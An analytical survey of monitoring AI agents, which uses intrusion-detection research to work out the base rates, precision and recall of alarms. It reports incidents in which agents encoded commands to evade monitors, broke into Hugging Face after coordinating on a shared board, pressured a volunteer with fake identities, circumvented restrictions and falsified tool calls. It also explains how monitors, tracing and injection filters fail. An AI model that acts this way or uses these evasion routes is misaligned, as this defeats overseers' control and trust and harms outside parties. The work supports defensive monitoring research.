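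A monitor can miss even a necessary step if it happens outside the data the monitor reads. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* describes a tampered software package that supplies an agent with tools. While doing the job the user asked for, the package also reads the credentials, copies them to a hidden file and posts them to the attacker's server. The agent's own record shows a normal tool call and a normal result, so a monitor that reads only that record will miss the theft, although both required steps took place. A trace of the machine's system calls would show them, but the paper notes that a malicious agent could in principle detach or interfere with the program that records the trace.

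## What network intrusion detection found

People who defend computer networks have been balancing missed intrusions against false alarms since the 1980s. They have published error rates for working detectors, interviewed the staff who answer the alarms and, at one supercomputing centre, tallied the causes of more than 14 million alarms.

### Three families of detector and their errors

Much of anomaly detection goes back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which starts from the hypothesis that exploiting a weakness in a computer requires using the computer abnormally. If that were true, every intrusion would require abnormal use, so an alarm on abnormal use would miss no intrusions.

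Denning's model keeps a statistical profile of each user's habits, such as the number of failed logins in an hour, and reports values that don't fit. One of its tests flags any value more than d standard deviations from the user's average. Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 1/d² of values lie that far out, whatever their distribution. With d = 4, the limit is 6.25%, which is far too high a false-positive rate for detecting a rare attack. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 100,000 would require a d of about 316. Actual rates are usually well below the limit, but a defender has to measure them to know by how much.

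Anomaly detectors raise false alarms when honest people change their habits, and they miss intruders who behave like the people they impersonate. Axelsson noted that an attacker can also train the detector to classify the attack as normal.

Signature detectors do better on attacks that someone has already described and worse on new ones. Designers can make a signature more general so that it catches more variants of an attack, but it then also matches more honest activity. Vendors can't keep commercial signatures secret, so a competent intruder can study them and change the parts of an attack that they match.

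Specification-based detection needs no examples of attacks. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt (1997), in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems*, wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with full administrator rights. One of these, rdist, copies files between machines. It creates a temporary file and then changes that file's permissions. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the temporary file with a link to another file, and rdist would change that file's permissions instead. A rule that rdist may change permissions only on files it created detects this attack, even if the person who wrote the rule has never heard of it. But someone has to write a specification for every program, and omitting a legitimate behaviour causes false alarms, while permitting too much causes missed attacks.

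### Axelsson's review of detectors

Axelsson's calculation led to a target of catching 70% of intrusions while flagging no more than 1 in 100,000 benign events. The second half of the paper compares published test results with this target, using the most favorable figure wherever a study gave a range.

The results for signature detectors came from a test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, using simulated traffic modelled on an Air Force base and a research institute. The best detector came close to the target, but two others had false-positive rates at least ten times higher. On attacks that were new to them, the detectors' recall fell sharply without a matching rise in false-positive rates. Axelsson suspected that the false-positive rates held up only because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. Such a test can make a detector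 look selective because it doesn't measure false alarms on unfamiliar legitimate traffic.

For anomaly detectors, Axelsson relied on Helman and Liepins's 1993 study of two systems, whose false-positive rates were all at least ten times the target. Several of the reviewed detectors missed the target by a factor of 10 to 1,000. At Axelsson's base rate, only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be true.

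Axelsson concluded that anomaly detection might have a long way to go and that the picture for signatures was less clear, but the evidence for this contrast is thin. In 1999, a third study, by Warrender and colleagues, tested six methods on the system calls of nine privileged Unix programs, mostly recorded on machines in everyday use. Two of the methods, the rule learner RIPPER and a hidden Markov model, came close to the target. Both learned from normal sequences of calls, as anomaly detectors do, although Axelsson did not count RIPPER as one. A likely reason for their success is that they monitored one program at a time, and a program's behavior varies much less than a person's.

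Axelsson also describes a check for any new detector. Ignoring some of an existing detector's alarms at random lowers its recall and its false-positive rate by the same proportion, and a new detector should have a lower false-positive rate than this at the same recall. Suppose a precondition signal fires in every theft and in 20% of benign sessions. Ignoring a fifth of its alarms at random leaves a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 16%. A malice detector that catches 80% of thefts is an improvement only if it flags fewer than 16% of benign sessions.

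### Why anomaly detection rarely reached operations

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors that used machine learning, but few network operators ran one. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued in *Outside the Closed World* that finding attacks differs from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded.

Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary messages, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. This works only if the training data covers everything normal, and network traffic varies too much for that. Even on a single network, basic quantities such as bandwidth and connection length can vary widely within hours.

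Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, and if the detector misses an intrusion, the organisation can lose its data. An anomaly detector therefore has to be far more accurate than a recommendation system to be worth using.

Sommer and Paxson call their third objection the semantic gap. A detector flags unusual activity, but an analyst needs to know whether it is an attack, and that depends on local policy. The same file-sharing traffic might break the rules at a bank and be routine at a university. Even a detector that correctly identified every unusual event would leave the analyst to work out which ones were harmful.

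Researchers also struggled to measure how well their detectors worked. Organisations seldom share their traffic because it contains private information, so many studies used the DARPA data, which was more than ten years old by then.

Sommer and Paxson considered machine learning better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding new ones. They advised researchers to choose a narrow target, to explain why the features they measure should reveal it, and to examine individual results by hand, including the correct ones, because a detector can be right for the wrong reason. RIPPER's success on single programs fits their advice about narrow targets.

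### What analysts mean by a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms, and interviews with 21 people from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and staff at the analyst's centre still have to look at every alarm.

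An earlier interview study had found that analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute the contradiction to people using the term differently. Some alarms go off when there is no security event. One analyst described a customer who sold a "drop table", presumably a folding table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. But most of the alarms that analysts complained about were what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule correctly matches the activity it was written to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for that activity. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that needs them for old software.

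False alarms from a precondition signal are benign triggers, meaning that the detected step did occur but was not part of an attack. For example, when an alarm goes off during an honest deployment, the agent has read the token.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted how common each kind of alarm was at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. They sorted the network alarms from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

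| Cause | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7.06 million | 49% |
| Failed attacks | 3.95 million | 27% |
| Unknown | 3.42 million | 24% |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |

Precision is about 0.008% if only successful attacks count, and about 27% for the same alarms if failed attacks count too. Most of the failed attacks were scans, in which an outsider tries many addresses to find a weak machine.

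Counting alarms also exaggerates the number of successful attacks. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password. No alarm went off before or during the break-in. Two minutes later, the intruder began using the server to scan other machines. The scanning set off 1,101 alarms over the next few hours, nearly as many as the table shows for all successful attacks. That was far more than the average machine's 0.14 alarms in a four-hour period, yet an analyst did not cut the server off until almost three and a half hours after the first alarm.

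The centre had a nine-person security team. An automatic system handled 45% of the alarms, mostly by blocking the address responsible, but that left almost 14,000 a day. By Yang and colleagues' figures, about two in five of the alarms handled automatically were benign triggers. The centre could tolerate this because blocking an outside address does little harm, and many of the harmless addresses probably belonged to security companies running routine scans.

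Even with so many network alarms, four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 could not be detected from them. These figures come from one research centre with an unusually open network and exclude alarms from software on individual machines. The unknown quarter may also include attacks that nobody noticed.

The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed still trusted alarms from rules they had written for their own networks that combined evidence from several sources. One said these deserved "high respect". They disliked commercial products that gave no reason for an alarm. To judge an alarm, they often needed facts that no security log contained. One team investigated a large flow of data to another company before discovering that its customer had just bought that company. Another analyst learned that a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because its staff did not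 work then.

These are the opinions of a small group, two-thirds of whom worked in the UK, and the study did not measure whether the trusted alarms were more often correct. People may prefer rules just because they wrote them. But a rule's author knows why it fired, so they can check the alarm more quickly.

### Ranking signals by how hard they are to avoid

Summiting the Pyramid, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense launched in 2023, grades detection rules by how much work an attacker must do to evade them. It builds on the Pyramid of Pain, in which the security researcher David Bianco ranked clues by how much trouble attackers have in changing them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense sorts observables, meaning anything a log can record, into five levels:

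| Level | What the observable depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every way of carrying out the technique | Registry entries that appear for any scheduled task |
| 4 | Some ways of carrying out the technique | The event that Windows logs when someone schedules a task with a standard tool |
| 3 | A tool that is already on the machine | Commands specific to a program that comes with Windows |
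| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings | AdFind's command-line arguments |
| 1 | A value that the attacker can change freely | A file name or an internet address |

A letter after the number shows whether the data comes from an application (A), ordinary user-level activity (U) or the core of the operating system, called the kernel (K). Kernel data is the hardest for an attacker to bypass.

A rule that requires several observables at once gets the lowest of their levels. The AdFind rule scores 1U because it requires the file name as well as the arguments. If it checks the original name stored inside the program file instead of the file name, it scores 2U, because an attacker then has to edit or recompile the program to evade the rule.

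The project's first version concentrated on robustness and set precision aside. According to *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), users then asked for fewer false positives, and the second version gave them a procedure for reducing these. A defender first looks for a spanning set, which is a set of observables at least one of which will appear however someone carries out the technique. If there are several, the defender picks the one most specific to malicious behaviour, and then excludes activity known to be harmless. A spanning set can be one step that all routes share or a group of alarms that covers each route separately, such as one alarm for each place where an agent might find a token.

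### A worked example: scheduled tasks

Windows users can schedule tasks, which are programs that run automatically at a set time. Intruders use scheduled tasks to keep their software running on a machine. *Components of a Robust Detection*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives the example of a malicious program called Shamoon. An alarm on the hash, or fingerprint, of Shamoon's file would almost never fire on honest work, but an intruder could evade it by changing one byte of the file.

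The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* starts with an alarm on new scheduled tasks in Windows. Creating a task by any method adds an entry to each of two keys in the Registry, the Windows settings database. An alarm on these entries scores 5K and works as a precondition signal. But it also fires on a lot of legitimate activity, because administrators schedule daily maintenance and Microsoft Office schedules its own updates.

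The guide therefore recommends a different signal, Event 4698, which scores 4A. Windows records this event when someone schedules a task through the Task Scheduler window, PowerShell or the command-line program schtasks.exe. It does not record the event when someone writes the task directly into the Registry, so the alarm misses tasks created that way.

This may not be a good trade. Event 4698 avoids false alarms from unrelated changes under the two Registry keys, but it still fires on most honest tasks because administrators normally use the standard tools. It also misses a route that honest users seldom need. A defender could keep a separate alarm for Registry entries with no matching Event 4698, which should be rare in honest work. The guide gives no false-alarm counts for either signal and tells defenders to measure them on their own networks.

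The guide's next step is to exclude harmless tasks by the commands they run rather than by their names. Windows ignores a task's name when running it, so an attacker can give a malicious task the name of an approved one. The command is much harder to disguise because it determines what the task does. The guide's first exclusion is a task that launches an Adobe program from a folder that ordinary users cannot modify. An intruder who already has administrator rights could still replace the Adobe program and use the exclusion to avoid detection.

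How much an exclusion helps depends on what it removes. If it removes a share e of the benign events and a share m of the attacks, it multiplies the likelihood ratio by

(1 − m) / (1 − e)

An exclusion list that covers 90% of honest tasks and no attacks makes the likelihood ratio ten times larger. If one alarm in 3,000 was true without the list, about one in 300 is true with it. To reach one in two, the list would have to cover about 99.97% of honest tasks. That might be possible on a server that runs the same jobs every night, but is unlikely in an office where people keep installing software. An attacker who learns what is on the list can make attacks match it, which pushes m towards 1. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense advises organisations to keep their exclusions private even when the rules are public.

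### Ambiguous techniques and chains

When a technique is ambiguous, such as looking up a machine's network settings, defenders can't infer intent, whichever observable they monitor. Feffer and colleagues wrote that defenders typically don't use signs of these techniques to detect attacks. They suggested considering the details of the action, the steps around it, and intelligence about who is attacking the organisation's industry.

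Techniques can be chained in two ways. Direct correlation reports only when every step in a set occurs, preferably steps that depend on each other, such as reading a token and then using it. If an attack needs all of the steps, the chain misses nothing that the separate alarms would have caught. Loose correlation counts the different alarms that fire on one machine or user and reports when the count passes a threshold.

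Loose correlation can be very selective. Suppose each of ten ways of gathering information about a network sets off an alarm, and an honest user has a 5% chance of using each on a given day. If the choices are independent, about 40% of users set off at least one alarm, but only about 1 in 1,000 set off four or more. In practice the choices are not independent, since a technician tracing a fault may use most of the ten within an hour. Loose correlation also lacks the guarantee of a precondition signal, because an intruder can spread the work over several machines, and a theft that takes two steps will never reach a threshold of four.

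Feffer and colleagues found that requiring attack steps to occur in a strict order often has more drawbacks than benefits, and that few organisations do it. Choosing logs is also difficult, because a source can record the right event and still be too noisy or too slow to help. So Cunningham and Feffer rate each source on six measures, including how much data it generates and how quickly it reports.

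The 2026 version of Summiting the Pyramid scores detection rules for precision as well as robustness. According to Feffer, software reads a rule and looks up standard scores for the log fields it uses. The resulting score can help a defender compare two rules, but it cannot give the share of alarms that will be true on a particular network, because that depends on how often the network is attacked and what its honest users do.

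### What carries over to agents

The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers also applies to agents. When a token alarm goes off during a deployment, correcting the rule won't help, because the rule correctly detected that the agent read the token. Judging the alarm requires knowing why the agent read it. On a network, that information is often missing from the logs, and an analyst has to telephone the customer or find out which company has bought another. An agent's session usually begins with a written request and continues with a record of what the agent read and did. A language model can compare the request with the record and explain the alarm in a sentence that an analyst can check. This closes much of Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap.

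The objection about training data is also weaker for a language model, which has already been trained on descriptions of many kinds of ordinary computer work and so doesn't have to learn what is normal from one company's logs. But its developers still need realistic honest sessions to measure how often it is wrong, and companies have the same reasons to keep those sessions private as they do their network traffic.

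Specifications may also become more practical. Ko and colleagues had to write one for each program, whereas a model could draft one for each session from the user's request, listing, for instance, the files and servers that a deployment should need. A draft could still cause a false alarm by leaving out a legitimate step, or let an attack through by allowing too much.

A language model that reads the record of an agent's session can be misled by it, because an attacker may have written part of the text. Network detectors mostly avoided this danger. For example, persuasive text does not change the result of a rule that checks whether a Registry key exists. Summiting the Pyramid's preference for signals that an attacker cannot control therefore applies to agents too, as does its preference for data from the kernel over data from an application. The agent's own record of its tool calls is closer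 to application data.

The counts from the supercomputing centre are a poor guide to how often agents are attacked, because strangers scan any open network all day but can reach an agent only through something it reads. Monitoring agents still raises the same problem of deciding what to count as an attack. A company that counts every planted instruction will report a much higher base rate than one that counts only the instructions its agents obeyed.

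## How often agents misbehave in practice

The base rates in the calculations above, such as 1 session in 10,000, were illustrative. AI companies and outside investigators have published counts of real misbehaviour by agents, which imply rates from about 1 run in 12 to 1 in 70 million. The rates vary so widely partly because the agents were doing very different work and partly because each organisation counted something different.

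### Alerts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 it reported that its monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate testing. Some agents had encoded their commands to get past monitors, and some had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had detected no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

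Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, infer that OpenAI's system escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions for review. That is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. It is an alert rate, though, and the base rate could be lower or higher. The number of true alerts equals the number of alerts times precision, and it also equals the number of attacks times recall. If a is the share of sessions that raise an alert, then

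π = a × precision / r

The base rate of misbehavior equals the alert rate times precision divided by recall, so it is higher than the alert rate whenever precision is higher than recall. Suppose 1 session in 20,000 raises an alert. With a precision of 10% and a recall of 80%, the base rate is 1 in 160,000. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 10%, it is about 1 in 2,200. Alerts from deliberate testing must be excluded from the count first, because they are correct alerts but no agent misbehaved in real use.

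Monitors probably catch some kinds of misbehaviour much more often than others. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring of its training runs reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, in which a model cheats to get a high score. But basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors when the evaluator METR tried them, even after METR had warned the monitor about the attack. A monitor can also miss an incident that nobody designed to fool it. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read an agent's reasoning, on the records of real break-ins by its models. They missed the break-in that worried the company most, because the agent had reasoned at length that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that as true.

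An alert count also leaves out sessions that no monitor watched. OpenAI's monitoring covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running during its cybersecurity evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of those evaluations. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) relays OpenAI's view that such monitors would have paged its security staff more than a day before the breach.

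The absence of top-level alerts in 20 million sessions is limited evidence that the worst misbehavior is rare. If sessions were independent, it would put the rate of such alerts below about 1 in 7 million, at the 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to alerts from one monitor watching one kind of work. If the monitor caught only a tenth of the worst cases, the limit on the rate of those cases would be ten times higher.

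According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of these after automated filtering. The flag rate is 10 to 200 times higher than OpenAI's escalation rate. But people read only about one in every 1 to 2 million transcripts, which is 10 to 200 times lower than OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's agents look much worse or much better than OpenAI's depending on which stage of the pipeline is compared, so neither comparison is much evidence of how the agents behave.

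Changes in monitoring coverage also make alert counts hard to compare over time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes expanding offline monitoring to most other internal uses of the company's frontier agents. An increase in alerts after that date might only mean that more agents were monitored.

### Per action, per session and per deployment

Some published rates are per completion, a much smaller unit than a session. A completion is a single response from the model, often one that contains a tool call. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises what Anthropic's offline monitoring found for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000.

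Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions had 101 tool calls on average. If each call takes one completion, a rate of 1 in 500,000 completions equals at most about 1 in 5,000 sessions. For circumventing a restriction, the upper limit is 1 in 100 sessions, which no longer seems rare. These limits assume that each incident happens in a separate session. An agent that circumvents one restriction will probably try again in the same session, so the true share of sessions should be lower.

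The rate per deployment matters most to the people responsible for a deployment. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 goes badly wrong. A company that runs a million sessions a month should expect ten such sessions a month and is almost certain to have at least one. A team that runs 1,000 sessions a month should expect to wait about eight years for its first. Both have the same π and would get the same precision from the same monitor, but the small team would answer alarms for years and find almost no sessions that had gone badly wrong.

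### Two incidents in cybersecurity tests

Rates are much higher in tests where agents try to break into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

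The conditions were unusually permissive, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

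The 8.2% is also an average over models with very different rates. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The remaining five models had no incidents in 44 runs between them, though with so few runs their true rate could still be as high as 6.6%.

The 122 runs were not independent, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate calculated as if they were, about 4% to 15%, is unreliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent. The ten affected runs are therefore much weaker evidence about frequency than ten separate incidents would be.

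The Hugging Face break-in was a more extreme case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks to many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat.

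The share of agents that joined the attack could be from 0.7% to 7%, because the total number of agents is given only as "tens of thousands". The number that joined is also approximate. METR notes that its data missed a small fraction of the activity and that it had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents because there was so much material. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated also contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, which makes it harder to estimate a base rate by reading transcripts.

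### What clustering does to a base rate

The formulas for precision are still correct when attacks come in clusters, provided that π is the attack rate in the sessions someone is looking at. But the long-run average rate may then not match the rate in any actual week. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of joining an attack, a batch of 30,000 agents would contain about three attackers, and almost never 700.

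Take a hypothetical company that runs 50 million sessions in five months, with 700 attacks that all fall in one batch of 30,000 sessions. The average base rate is about 1 in 71,000, while the rate within the batch is 2.3%. For alarms on two necessary conditions, one common in benign work and one rare, this gives:

| Benign frequency q | Precision over five months | Precision in the affected batch | Alarms in a normal batch | Alarms in the affected batch |
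|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 7% | 9,000 | 9,490 |
| 0.01 | 0.14% | 70% | 300 | 993 |

The number of alarms more than triples with the rarer step, and someone who watched only the total would notice. It rises by about 5% with the common step, which could easily pass for an ordinary busy day. A necessary condition that seems useless on average can be quite good at revealing a mass incident, but only if it is fairly rare in benign work. It may not be rare in a cybersecurity evaluation, where honest agents also spend their time exploiting software.

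Clustering also changes how much low recall matters. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each of the 700 attackers, it would miss all of them less than once in a thousand times, and the first alarm might be enough to stop the rest. But misses cluster for the same reasons as attacks. If 700 agents use the same method and the monitor doesn't recognise it, the monitor may miss every one.

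### Choosing a denominator

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to outside systems. One incident consisted of four runs against the same target, so there were six runs in all, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

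The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). It found the same four incidents, now totaling seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is a rate of about 1 in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure. The rate fell because the wider search added only one run to the incidents but a very large number of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely.

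This search is also a rare full-scale example of a precondition signal used as a first stage. An agent cannot attack an outside system over the internet without reaching the internet, so the first scan looked for signs of access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. Used alone, the scan would have had a precision of about 1 in 1.3 million, too low for any human team to work with. But it removed 98% of the transcripts and kept every incident that Anthropic already knew about. It is harder to tell whether it also discarded unknown incidents, since the earlier search had looked thorough too.

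The base rate depends as much on how severe an action must be to count as on the choice of transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases with minimal effects on the world, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The base rate for a monitor meant to catch those cases as well would be higher than 1 in 69 million.

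Some incident counts can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, even when the total number of transcripts is known. Oracore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents related to scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but people tend to share transcripts in which something odd or funny happened, so uneventful deployments are underrepresented. The reported fivefold rise in incidents over six months could reflect more misbehaviour, more agents in use or more interest in posting about them.

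In most of these incidents, the agent was trying to finish its task. AISI concluded this about its case, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four. Such incidents belong with those of the overeager agents described earlier, even though some were elaborate. There is still no positive count of agents pursuing their own goals from which to estimate π, only limits such as the one implied by the absence of top-level alerts at OpenAI.

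### Planted instructions on the web

Prompt injection has two base rates, one for attempts and one for successes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000.

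Fewer than half of the matches in the crawl were real prompt injections. The rest were benign triggers from sources such as tutorials, news articles and code examples that discussed prompt injection.

Few of the real instructions were attempts at theft. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, which Khodayari and colleagues sorted by purpose. More than 8,000 were meant to make a model produce garbage. About 4,100 were defensive, telling AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and another 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Nine of those asked for the model's system prompt, the instructions its developer gives it, and four asked for secrets.

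The researchers also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing such instructions. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Given how rarely pages contain planted instructions, these rates imply that a model would obey one once in every 1.6 million to 62 million pages it read. An agent that read 20 pages per session would encounter a planted instruction about once every 6,200 sessions and obey one once every 78,000 to 3 million sessions.

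These estimates are probably too low for an agent that someone has reason to attack. A keyword search finds only instructions with familiar wording. A crawl of the public web also misses e-mails, private documents and software packages aimed at a particular company's agents, and an attacker who wants an access token would have little reason to wait for an agent to visit a web page. In addition, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, and an agent that often visits one of the 285 affected sites would face a far higher rate than the average.

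The choice between the two rates for π depends on the monitor's purpose. π should be the rate of attempts for a monitor that looks for planted text, and the rate of successes for a precondition signal for token theft. The rate of successes is 12 to 500 times lower on these figures.

### What GovAI asks the companies to publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that AI companies have not published enough for outsiders to judge how well their monitoring works. GovAI knows of only two companies that have published anything on the subject, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI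 reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

GovAI asks for four figures, and a fifth recommendation sets a condition on the tests behind them:

1. the share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human reviewers
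3. the share of those that the reviewers escalate
4. the time between an attack and its detection
5. synthetic attacks that resemble the attacks a real agent might carry out

An outsider could use the first three to turn a count of confirmed incidents into an estimate of π. Suppose a company confirms 5 incidents in 10 million sessions. It monitors half of the sessions, its pipeline sends 60% of synthetic attacks to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 80% of those. It would then detect 24% of incidents, so the estimate is 5 in 2.4 million, or 1 in 480,000, compared with 1 in 2 million from the raw count.

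The correction assumes that unmonitored sessions are no more dangerous than monitored ones. The Hugging Face break-in is a strong counterexample and a good reason to want coverage broken down by type of deployment. The calculation also requires the number of alerts that reviewers confirmed as real, which is not on GovAI's list.

### Base rates by setting

The range below for OpenAI's coding agents assumes guessed values of 10% to 100% for precision and 50% to 100% for recall. The other ranges come directly from the counts or from the conversions described above.

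| Setting | Count | Event | Range of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | About 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of sessions | Session with moderately severe misbehaviour | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 completions | Session with an unauthorised data transfer | Below about 1 in 5,000 |
| Claude transcripts of many kinds | 7 in 481 million | Break-in to an outside system | About 1 in 69 million |
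| Claude cyber evaluations with possible internet access | 6 in 141,000 | Break-in to an outside system | About 1 in 23,500 |
| ExploitGym agents at OpenAI | About 700 in tens of thousands | Agent that joined the attack | 0.7% to 7% |
| Cyber challenge with open internet access | 10 in 122 | Run with action against real people or organisations | 8% overall, 0% to 21% by model |
| Public web, attempts | 9,676 in 1.2 billion | Page with a planted instruction | About 1 in 124,000 |
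| Public web, successes | 0.2% to 8% of attempts | Page read that leads a model to obey | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.6 million |

Researchers often evaluate monitors at a base rate of 2%, as Abbasi and colleagues did, or 8%, as in PreAct-Bench. In the evidence covered here, rates that high occur only in cybersecurity tests with weakened safeguards or impossible tasks. For ordinary coding work, 2% is at least 100 times too high and may be 20,000 times too high. An alarm on a step that occurs in 30% of benign sessions would be correct 22% of the time at a base rate of 8% and 6% of the time at 2%. At 1 in 5,000, the top of the range for OpenAI's coding agents, about 1 in 1,500 alarms would be correct. At the bottom of that range, about 1 in 300,000 would be.

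## Benchmark tests of rules and language-model judges

To calculate a monitor's precision from a base rate, a company also needs the monitor's recall and false-positive rate. Researchers usually measure these on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled sessions that mostly come from language models. On several benchmarks, language-model judges do much better than pattern rules. But error rates vary so much between benchmarks that a score on one is a poor predictor of the score on another. At the base rates of ordinary coding work, most of the judges' alarms would probably be false.

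### StepShield

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared four monitors on sessions of coding agents. It started from 127 incident patterns, which cover data theft, privilege escalation, hijacked computing resources, tampered software packages, destruction and hidden back doors. Team members had seen agents do some of these in real use, such as copying API keys to an outside address while moving a data pipeline. Other patterns came from databases of attack techniques, software flaws and AI failures.

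For each pattern, a language model (GPT-4o or Claude 3) wrote pairs of sessions with the same task. In the clean session, the agent does the task as asked. For the harmful session, the prompt specified a violation and the step where it should begin. Sessions had 3 to 20 steps, each with an action and a brief reason for it. Another model independently labelled every session, and four authors reviewed the disagreements and 20% of the other sessions.

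The main results come from 216 sessions, 108 harmful and 108 clean, based on incident patterns that nobody had used in developing the monitors. The monitors were:

- 847 pattern rules that search each step for suspicious text
- 23 hand-written constraints, with thresholds set on training sessions
- a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, that reads each step together with the five before it
- a cascade that runs the rules first and consults the judge only when they are unsure

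The last three columns below follow from the error rates by Bayes' formula.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 8.9% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.96 | 7.8% | 1 in 10,400 |
| Judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 60% | 1 in 580 |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 1.7 | 13% | 1 in 5,900 |

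An alarm from the pattern rules is almost no evidence that a session is harmful. The rules fired on 93 harmful sessions and 84 clean ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The constraints fired on more clean sessions than harmful ones, by one.

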